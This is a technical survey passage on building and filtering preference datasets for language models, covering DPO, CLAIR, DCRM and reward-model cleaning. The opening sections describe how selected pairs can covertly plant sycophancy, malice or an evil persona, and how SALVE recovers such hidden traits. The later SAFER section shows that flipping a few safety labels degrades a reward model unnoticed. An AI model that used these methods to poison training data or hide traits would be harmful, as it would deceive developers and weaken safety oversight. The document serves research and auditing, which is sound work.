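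Suppose that $w$ averages 0.02 across a dataset and varies randomly from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. Then 50.8% of pairs point towards the behaviour, which no reader could tell from chance. Over 100 pairs, the sum of $w$ averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 10. Over 75,000 pairs, it averages 1,500, with a standard deviation of about 274. The sum's average grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

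Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea by computing $w$ for every pair in an ordinary preference dataset and training only on the highest-scoring ones. When the system prompt asked for answers in Spanish, the selected pairs contained no Spanish, yet the trained model began to answer in Spanish. The method also made models prefer particular animals and adopt the persona of an evil ruler. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs worked on models from other families, which fits the assumption that different models have similar $\psi$.

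The account rests on approximations and explains the direction of an effect better than its size, but it fits the sycophancy results well. Blank and colleagues used the same selection method to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic of Olmo 3's fixed pairs. Training on these raised sycophancy by less than three points more than training on 25,000 random ones. Selection made a clear difference on the older Tülu 2.5 dataset, which doesn't rely on two generators with fixed roles, so presumably some of its pairs point towards sycophancy and others away from it. In the fixed pairs, the same two models wrote every contrast, and nearly all the contrasts may point slightly in the same direction.

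### Recovering a hidden trait in words

If a dataset acts like a hidden system prompt, one can try to find the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) does this with a method called SALVE. It shows that when a model writes responses under a secret system prompt, no other prompt makes those responses more probable on average. Searching for the prompt that best fits the data should therefore find the secret prompt or one with a similar meaning.

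Searching through all possible sentences is impractical, so SALVE works in three steps. It begins with a "soft prompt", a block of numbers in place of the system prompt, and adjusts them until the model predicts the training data as well as possible. It then asks the same model to write out its system prompt in words. Since the answer is often generic or confused, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, sampling many candidates for each sentence and keeping those that best help the model predict the data.

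Models that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls generated lists of numbers, and 18 of 20 prompts recovered from those lists included the right animal. An earlier method that also turns soft prompts into text got 17 right. Seven other prompt-search methods never found the animal, and several returned gibberish.

SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had hardly changed the trained model's preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect on the two Llama models in the study. The preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A dataset can therefore contain a trait that appears under one training method but not another.

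For preference data, SALVE looks for the prompt with the lowest DPO loss. Hu and colleagues used the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to select 25,000 pairs from Tülu 2.5 that would teach sycophancy and another 25,000 that would teach malice. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways training might change behaviour, and a judge checked whether any guess named the hidden trait.

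For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait most of the time. Prompts from random pairs almost never did, so false alarms were rare. One prompt recovered from the malicious set began with an instruction to imagine being a malevolent AI. Readers still need to treat the output sceptically because it can include irrelevant details. For example, a prompt recovered from the sycophantic set contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by strong views about carbohydrates.

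In all these tests, the researchers had hidden the trait on purpose. A real dataset may teach dozens of things at once, and a single prompt will probably describe only the strongest. Olmo 3's fixed pairs would be a natural next test, because their effect is known and arose by accident.

### What an audit can certify

A dataset maker can read a random sample of pairs to estimate the most common that any visible kind of content could be. If it reads 300 pairs and finds none that reward giving in to the user, it can be 95% confident that such pairs make up less than 1% of the dataset. Olmo 3's data would easily pass this check. But the check can't rule out a bias too small to see in any one pair.

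A feature audit is broader. The results on Dolci show that it can predict how a policy will change on prompts like those in the dataset, but it can't rule out changes on other kinds of prompts. In Olmo 3's preference data, no user tells the model that its correct answer is wrong, so none of the prompts match the situation in which the sycophancy appears.

Training a small trial policy tests behaviour directly, but a trial can be too small to reveal a large effect. Training on 10,000 of the fixed pairs raised Olmo's sycophancy by less than two points, which a developer could easily dismiss, while training on the full set raised it by about 26 points.

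Measuring the generators fills part of this gap, and it is possible before they have written a single pair. The dataset maker runs the same behavioural tests on each generator and compares the one that will write the chosen responses with the one that will write the rejected ones. For a pool of generators, Blank and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$s_C=\frac{\sum_i n_i\,\sigma_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

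Here $\sigma_i$ is the sycophancy rate of generator $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of chosen responses that it wrote. The same formula with rejected responses gives $s_R$. With this calculation, the judged half of Olmo 3's data fitted the trend from the fixed pairs. The paper recommends choosing generators with similar rates, which usually means using a judge and a large pool.

A large ratio is a good reason to change the generators or test the trained policy carefully, but a small one is weaker reassurance, as the Qwen3 14B and 4B pairs show. Also, not every trait follows the generators. Resistance to jailbreaks didn't when Geng and colleagues trained on the Llama pair.

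The tests also cover only behaviours that somebody thought to measure, though prompts recovered by SALVE could suggest more. Running many tests takes little compute. For the question about ice, a dataset maker could reply "Are you sure?" after each generator explains that ice is less dense than water, and count how often it changes its answer.

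## Comparing generated pairs with perturbed pairs

A dataset maker who wants to improve how a policy explains why ice floats can sample several answers and have a judge choose between them, or pair one answer with an altered copy. Experiments seldom show which method works better because the datasets they compare usually differ in several ways. Jin and colleagues' datasets, for example, differed in both size and prompts.

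A fair comparison uses the same prompts, number of pairs and policy. If one method uses GPT-4, the other should too. The training method is harder to hold fixed, because a loss that works well on one dataset may work badly on another. The best solution is to train on every dataset with every training method and report all the results.

### Four datasets for one policy

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, came close to this standard. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as the helper in the three that needed new responses or labels:

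- **CLAIR:** Llama answers and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer. The revision is chosen and the original is rejected.
- **On-policy judging:** Llama answers twice and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.
- **Off-policy judging:** The pairs come from UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses and a judge had already scored them.
- **Stronger preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo answers from scratch. Its answer is chosen and Llama's is rejected.

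After filtering, the on-policy set had 32,000 pairs and the others 29,000 each.

CLAIR makes a pair by improving the rejected response, whereas most perturbation methods damage the chosen one. If Llama writes that trapped air keeps ice afloat, the revision replaces "trapped air" with "lower density" and keeps the rest. The rejected response therefore contains a mistake the policy made itself. The drawback is that the revising model must be able to produce the right answer, which isn't necessary for damaging a good one.

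GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything else. In one published example, Llama miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrects the number from two to three, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used token overlap and edit distance to measure how similar the paired responses in each dataset were. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

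| Dataset | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judging | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judging | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs are the most alike, but only slightly more alike than two answers from the same model. By comparison, the ice answer and its factual reversal have a word overlap of 88%. A typical CLAIR revision therefore changes much more than one fact.

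### The result depends on the loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset in five ways, including DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and two versions of their own method, anchored preference optimization (APO). Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The version called APO-zero has the loss

$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)$$

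DPO only widens the gap between the two rewards, whereas APO-zero also pushes $r_c$ up and $r_r$ down. With $\beta$ at 0.1, log-ratios of +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one give an APO-zero loss of −0.24, while −5 and −15 give −0.20. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but the APO-zero loss is lower when the chosen response has become more probable. The other version, APO-down, makes both responses less probable, especially the rejected one. It is meant for policies that already write better answers than the chosen ones.

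The table gives the gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at about 41% on both. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Dataset | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | Best method, June version | Best method, August version | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 | APO-zero |
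| On-policy judging | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 | APO-zero |
| Off-policy judging | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 | +4.80 | APO-down |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 | Supervised fine-tuning |

CLAIR gives the largest gain, but only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, on-policy judging does better on both versions. On-policy judging also does better on AlpacaEval 2, where its best gain is 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for CLAIR.

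The lead is also uncertain. The June version has 988 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about three points, and picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results for every dataset. About four of CLAIR's 7.65 points come from trivia questions, where Llama's score rose from 34% to 49%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 44% to 39%.

The comparison between CLAIR and the stronger-preferred set is more convincing. In both, GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen response and Llama the rejected one, and the only planned difference is whether GPT-4 Turbo starts from Llama's answer. CLAIR leads by 5.6 and 8.2 points with DPO, and by 9.4 and 10.8 with APO-zero. But when Llama was trained only to imitate the chosen responses, the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch worked better than its revisions. The quality of a pair evidently depends on more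 than how good its answers are, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that mediocre answers can make good pairs.

The formula for pairs from two separate generators suggests why. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $p_+$ describes the model that writes the chosen ones, DPO pulls the policy towards

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

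When $\beta$ is 1, this equals $p_+$, and the policy would become a copy of GPT-4 Turbo. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses this case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But these experiments set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If GPT-4 Turbo is 1.5 times as likely as Llama to write a response, the formula multiplies that response's probability by about 58 before rescaling. Training stops long before the policy matches the formula, but it moves the policy towards exaggerating everything that distinguishes GPT-4 Turbo from Llama, including style. A revision copies part of Llama's answer, which leaves fewer differences to exaggerate. The formula fits CLAIR only loosely because it assumes that the two responses are independent.

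### Damaged copies as rejected responses

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) kept the chosen responses fixed and varied only the rejected ones. Each prompt was a school mathematics problem with the first few steps of a correct solution, and the chosen response was the next step. The rejected response was either the same step with random digits or a weaker model's step. They trained Falcon2 11B with DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, AQuA (harder algebra problems) and ARC (science questions).

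| Rejected step | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Correct step with random digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 2B's step | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 7B's step | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| One of each: random digits and Llama 7B's step | 56.6 | 32.7 | 77.5 |

Randomising digits, one of the crudest perturbations possible, worked best in mathematics. Llama's steps did slightly better on science, but the one-point gap is within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods. A weak model sometimes writes a correct step, so Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in its steps too. They also left out steps without digits when they altered the correct solutions.

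Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that neither generated nor edited pairs were clearly better when the policy wrote both. Their method, RISE, samples five solutions to each problem and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. The policy then changes about ten tokens in a step of the correct solution, for example by replacing a number or deleting a term, to make an edited pair. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

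| Training data | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 48.3 |
| Sampled pairs | 58.2 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs | 58.1 | 50.3 |
| Both | 59.9 | 51.0 |

The combined set contains more pairs, which could explain part of its lead. However, giving Qwen2 more edited pairs per problem made it worse, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the lead. The two kinds of pair also seem to correct different mistakes. Sampled pairs alone did not reduce wrong substitutions or missing terms, but adding edited pairs did.

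RISE, like CLAIR, needed a change to the loss. When two responses are nearly identical, DPO can easily lower the probability of both, so Xu and colleagues added a term that raises the chosen response's probability whenever it falls below its starting value. This improved Qwen2's score on MATH by half a point.

Rao and colleagues' damaged copies also worked better on average than ordinary rejected responses. Llama 3 8B became more truthful with them, but it scored 62.9 on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 67.6 with the ordinary data.

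In Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from One Another*, the damage goes into another model's responses. Their method, Delta Preference Transfer, has one generator write both responses and puts one of three failures into the rejected one:

- a contradiction after a sound start
- a conclusion that comes too early
- an invented outside justification for correct reasoning

The method aims to teach the policy whatever the generator does better, without using a judge or assuming that the generator is stronger overall. With Qwen3 4B as the policy, it consistently improved mathematical reasoning. It matched or beat other ways of transferring skills with preference pairs, as well as distillation, in which the policy imitates another model. With Nemotron Nano 9B as the generator, the policy moved closer to the generator's responses but changed little on prompts where the policy's own responses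 were already preferred.

A conclusion that comes too early will usually make the rejected response shorter, so length can still predict the label.

*VisualDeltas* (2026) degrades the input instead of the answer. A 7B model answers a question about an image twice, once from a clear copy and once from a low-resolution copy, and the answer from the clear copy is preferred. Training on these pairs raised the model's score on questions about tables by 0.8 points, or by 3.5 when each pair matched a correct preferred answer with a wrong rejected one. Preferring a 7B model's answers to a 3B model's raised the score by 0.9 points, and preferring a 32B model's to a 7B model's raised it by 4.2. A model can therefore get most of the benefit of a larger model's answers from its own, if someone can check which are right. Both sets of pairs based on model size also lowered the score on visual mathematics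 by 2 to 3 points.

### Measuring wanted and unwanted differences

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to put the contrast within a pair into one number. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

The numerator represents the desired difference between the two responses and grows with $r_\Delta$, the gap between their reward model scores. The denominator represents their total difference and adds $e_\Delta$, their edit distance in tokens, to $p_\Delta$, the gap between their log probabilities under the policy before training.

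Suppose the chosen response is the full answer about ice, and it scores two points above the rejected response, with a log-probability gap of 5. If the rejected response is the factual reversal, the edit distance is 4 words and the DCRM is 0.381/10, or 0.038. If the rejected response is "Ice floats because it is cold, and cold things rise", the edit distance is 26 words and the DCRM is 0.381/32, or 0.012. The reversal gives a higher DCRM because it produces the same difference in quality with fewer changed words.

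Huang and Goyal used this measure to compare three kinds of dataset: one generator with a reward model choosing, two generators with a reward model choosing, and two generators with fixed roles. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B with DPO. The table shows each dataset's DCRM, multiplied by 100,000, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Pairs | DCRM, Llama 2 | Win rate, Llama 2 | DCRM, Llama 3.2 | Win rate, Llama 3.2 |
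|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 12.6 | | 14.2 |
| Policy's own responses, reward model chooses | 4.54 | 22.4 | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B's responses, reward model chooses | 2.87 | 15.9 | 3.15 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B's responses, reward model chooses | 1.59 | 15.5 | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, reward model chooses | 1.13 | 14.1 | 1.17 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

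The last two rows contain the same responses. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in about 30% of pairs, and ignoring those preferences lowered Llama 3.2's score by almost ten points. Fixed labels did not cause a similar drop in Geng and colleagues' data, where the judge agreed with more of the labels and both generators came from one family. The one-generator rows have an unfair advantage because they use the best and worst of five samples, while the two-generator rows use a single response from each model.

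Across a larger set of trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. The reward gap alone had a correlation of 0.43. The correlations were negative for edit distance (−0.51) and the log-probability gap (−0.55), so training on pairs with less total difference tended to produce better policies.

GPT-4o-mini also listed the three most prominent differences in 200 pairs from each dataset. In Llama 3.2's own pairs, 43% of the differences were ones the policy should learn, such as greater helpfulness, compared with 36% in the fixed pairs. When the policy was trained on its own pairs, 38% of the changes in its responses were wanted, compared with 23% when it was trained on the fixed pairs. For instance, emoji were more common in Gemma's responses and became more common in the policy's.

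A dataset maker can choose the pair of samples with the highest DCRM instead of pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest. For Llama 3.2's own samples, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2, it made almost no difference, probably because that model's samples were already similar. Similarity is useful only if the responses also differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward gap and chose responses only for their similarity, Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%.

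All of these pairs were sampled, so applying the result to perturbed pairs is an inference. Errors in the reward model also affect DCRM. If the reward model gives higher scores to bold type, a pair that differs only in bold type will have a high DCRM.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The table compares the four main ways to make a pair. Contrasting prompts, as in RLCD, fall between judged samples and damaged copies, because one model writes both responses but writes each one in full.

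| | Judged samples from the policy | Two generators with fixed roles | Damaged copies | Copies revised by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the difference | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Known reason for the label | The judge's instructions | One model is better on average | The planned error | The reviser's instructions |
| Errors covered | Whatever the policy gets wrong | The weaker model's errors | Those on the list | Whatever the reviser can correct |
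| Closeness to the policy's output | Both responses | Often neither | The anchor, if the policy wrote it | The rejected response, and part of the chosen one |
| Source of hidden traits | The judge's choices | The contrast between the models | The editor's wording | The reviser's wording |
| Cost per pair | Several samples and a judgment | Two responses | A program or one edit | One sample and one rewrite |
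| Need for a strong model | As judge | None | Little | High |

The entries on hidden traits are partly inference. The sycophancy experiments showed that two generators with fixed roles can pass on a trait that no pair displays. The effect should be weaker in edited pairs because text copied into both responses cancels out, but the newly written parts could still carry the trait.

Knowing the reason for a label helps only if the label is right. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels based on model size against reference answers. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the larger model was right 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only 66% to 67% on reasoning problems. Edited pairs can also be mislabelled. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) set labels in advance, much as RMBoost does, and found that 83% of its purely synthetic pairs were accurate, compared with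 92% of pairs that drew on real users' behaviour.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) guards against failed edits by having a second model compare the original and edited responses in both orders and regenerating any pair that fails this check.

### The case for each

The main advantage of generated pairs is that nobody has to know the policy's flaws in advance. If the policy explains density correctly but then recommends an experiment that can't work, a sample will contain that mistake, whereas a list of planned errors probably won't. The breadth of generated pairs can also help in subjects outside the training data, as it did in science and code when Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics. Their pairs came from a 7B and a 3B model, and the answers weren't checked. They still did about as well in mathematics as pairs from the much stronger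 DeepSeek-R1 in which a correct answer was preferred to an incorrect one.

However, the breadth of generated pairs also brings in differences beyond the intended one. Curci and colleagues and Huang and Goyal both got poor results from generators with fixed roles. Sampling from the policy avoids much of this problem, so the argument for breadth supports judged on-policy pairs much more than pairing a large model with a small one.

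Perturbed pairs are easier to justify when the dataset maker already knows which mistake to remove, because the two responses in a pair differ in little besides that mistake. The results with random digits show that even a simple program can produce useful pairs.

The objection is that planned errors are much more concentrated than a policy's real ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) takes up a long-running disagreement about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or barely different. Suppose the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model and training runs to completion. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses should then follow

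$$p_-(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the policy blames trapped air in 10% of its answers about ice, and we want to reduce that to 1%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, only about 12% of the rejected answers should blame trapped air. If they all do, the dataset pushes the policy much harder than necessary. Real training stops early and has a limited number of pairs, so it needs a stronger contrast than 12% provides, but the rest of the rejected answers should still resemble what the policy writes.

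### Choosing by purpose

"Direct" in this table means that an experiment compared the options on the same policy. "Inference" means that the recommendation follows from related results.

| Purpose | Start with | Consider adding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | Judged samples from the policy | Revisions from a stronger model | **Direct** for on-policy samples (D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Huang and Goyal). **Direct** for revisions, but on one policy and only with APO-zero |
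| Factuality | Correct answers and copies with plausible errors | The policy's own wrong answers | **Direct** for misconceptions (Rao and colleagues) and arithmetic (Lahlou and colleagues). **Direct** for the mixture in mathematics (Xu and colleagues), **inference** for other facts |
| Safety | Judged samples from the policy | Pairs that differ only in whether the response complies | **Direct** for on-policy samples over fixed roles (*More is Less*). **Inference** for the edits |
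| Reward model robustness | Judged pairs, with quality edits in both directions and ties | Changes to length and formatting | **Direct** for adding edits and ties to existing pairs (Srivastava and colleagues). **Inference** that they beat an equal number of new judged pairs |

Not all papers agree that pairs for general helpfulness should contain only the policy's responses. *AIR* (2025) got its best results by pairing one response from the policy with one from another model. It also favoured pairs in which the chosen response scored at least 8 out of 10 and the rejected one scored two or three points lower, which fits the evidence that the widest gaps are not the best.

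If safety edits only produce pairs where the refusal is chosen over the answer, the policy may learn to refuse harmless requests as well. The dataset should therefore include harmless requests where the helpful answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.

Edited responses can help train a reward model even when they would be poor training data for a policy. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens chosen responses or strips their formatting to measure how much the reward model relies on length and formatting as shortcuts, then weights each training pair accordingly. It shortens a response only when the chosen one is much longer than the rejected one, and discards edited copies that differ too much from the original. For a small dataset, Tao and colleagues' noisy embeddings are another option.

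### When to mix

Combining generated and perturbed pairs makes most sense when sampling doesn't produce a usable rejected response for every prompt. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains a model to find clauses that two texts share, that appear in only one, or that conflict. Where possible, it uses a small model's wrong answer as the rejected response. If that answer is correct, empty or very different in size from the reference answer, the method uses a slightly altered reference answer instead. If that fails too, it drops the prompt.

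The same idea works with the policy's own samples, and how often the policy is right can decide the method. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and a dataset maker takes $n$ samples. The chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With five samples, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect responses is 94% when the policy is right half the time, but only 41% when it is right 90% of the time. In most of the remaining cases every sample is correct, so the dataset maker can damage one to make the rejected response. The chance is also 41% when the policy is right only 10% of the time, but in most of the remaining cases every sample is incorrect. A stronger model can then revise one to make the chosen response.

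This rule is an inference, and covering every prompt may not help. When Xu and colleagues took more samples per problem, they obtained pairs for more problems but trained worse policies. They suspect the policy almost always solved or almost always failed the added problems. A trial on a few thousand prompts, run with and without the edited pairs while keeping the total number of pairs fixed, would show whether the extra coverage helps.

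## Filtering the pairs and testing the trained model

Every method leaves some bad pairs in the dataset. A judge may prefer the false answer about trapped air, an edit may fail to damage the anchor, or a prompt may be so vague that neither response is better. Checks before training can find many of these pairs, and tests after training show what the model learned from the rest. The checks that take the least effort should come first, because there is no need to train on a dataset that fails one of them.

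### Human agreement on a random sample

The blind comparison of a random sample that tests labels by construction works for judged labels too. Suppose people agree with the label in 320 of 400 pairs, or 80%. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}}\approx 0.039$$

so agreement across the full dataset is probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

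Checkers label more accurately with help from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often different labelling methods reproduced a set of carefully verified labels. People working without language models matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, and the two together matched 87% and 77%. Each annotation cost between 10 and 70 cents, so a sample of 400 would cost $40 to $280.

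A random sample estimates the average error rate well but finds few rare errors. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong in some dangerous way, a sample of 400 will contain about two, and they will look like ordinary disagreement.

### Duplicates and near-ties

Duplicates give some comparisons extra weight, and they inflate test scores if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. Liu and colleagues removed pairs with the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. Exact matching of this kind misses a pair that appears twice with opposite labels, so the filter should also check for matches with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. In perturbed data, all pairs made from one anchor should go into the same split.

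The same team removed pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the matches were false alarms, such as common phrases.

A near-tie is a pair whose responses are about equally good, so its label is nearly random. In many of the pairs that the Skywork annotators discarded, the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in different words. But two responses can have similar wording and still differ in quality. The correct answer about ice and its factual reversal are nearly identical, and a filter based on text similarity would delete the very pairs that perturbation is meant to produce. Repeated judgments or a small gap in reward score are better signs of a near-tie. Neutral pairs that carry a tie label should stay in the dataset.

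### Cleaning with judges and reward models

People can't read a whole dataset, so developers use models to find suspicious pairs, then remove them or flip their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods on four preference datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. For some of the methods, the table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained policies' responses.

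| Cleaning method | Anthropic's dialogue data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models disagrees: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models disagrees: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
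| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most reward models disagreed with was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. In other tests, it raised the score in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and starting model.

Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and if the label was already correct, flipping makes it wrong.

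How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30%, but they varied the amount for only two methods, and the removal rate that gave the highest reward score ranged from 10% to 40% depending on the dataset and method. The voting and grading models are all reward models, so they may share biases that favour the voting method.

Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the experiment can't measure how many errors a method missed or how many good pairs it removed. A dataset maker can estimate the first by flipping the labels of some carefully checked pairs before cleaning. If they flip 200 and the filter catches 150, it finds about 75% of simple label errors. They can estimate the second by reading a sample of the removed pairs and counting the good ones.

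### Using human labels to guide the filters

Liu and colleagues cleaned a much larger collection, SynPref-40M, in two stages. It contains 40 million public preference pairs, and language models wrote the prompts or responses in over 99% of them.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs using search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then added up to eight similar pairs for each mistake and one for each correct answer given with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. The team repeated this eight times.

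In the second stage, they trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. The two reward models and the language models then sorted the rest of the collection without further human help, and about 26 million pairs remained.

People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months, the number would be closer to 100,000. A comparison on an early version of the data shows that these labels still made a large difference. The scores are reward model averages over several benchmarks after eight rounds.

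| Curation | Without flipped pairs | With flipped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | |
| Language models and a reward model, no human labels | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Language models guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The last column also helps explain Yeh and Li's results. Flipping added four points when human labels guided the filter and almost nothing when they didn't. In a separate check, people agreed with 92% of the flips based on the two Skywork reward models, but with only 57% and 61% of those based on two older public reward models. If a filter is right about only 57% of the flips, flipping produces labels that are close to random, whereas removing those pairs only makes the dataset smaller.

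The final 8B reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, raised the 8B model's average to 88.6.

Human labels were most useful when the annotators had help. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had search engines, language models and written criteria for each pair, the gain was 3.2 points.

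### Filtering for safety

General filters look for labels that seem wrong overall. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for pairs that weaken one particular trait. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and applied a sparse autoencoder to the models' internal activations. They kept 32 features that differed strongly between chosen and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. Each pair then gets the score

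$$\frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|},\qquad \Phi(y)=\sum_{\text{safe}}h_m(y)-\sum_{\text{unsafe}}h_n(y)$$

where $h_m(y)$ is the strength of feature $m$ in response $y$ and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. A high score means that the chosen response is much safer than the rejected one. The researchers dropped the pairs with the lowest scores or flipped those with the highest, and retrained two small reward models. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

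| Change to the data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Drop the lowest 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Drop a random 4% | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Flip the highest 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Flip the highest 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Flip a random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |

Shi and colleagues found that dropping pairs by score did modestly better on safety than dropping them at random, for both models and at all five removal rates they tried.

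The flipped pairs are more worrying. Flipping about 510 pairs, half a percent of this dataset, cut the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points but hardly changed its chat accuracy. A human check of 400 pairs would almost certainly miss the problem, and so would a test of chat alone. The method can find such pairs only for a trait someone has chosen to look for.

### Accuracy of the reward model

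A benchmark can show whether a reward model trained on the pairs ranks new responses correctly. The original RewardBench is now so easy that it no longer separates good models. Even in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of which came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above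 every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics*.

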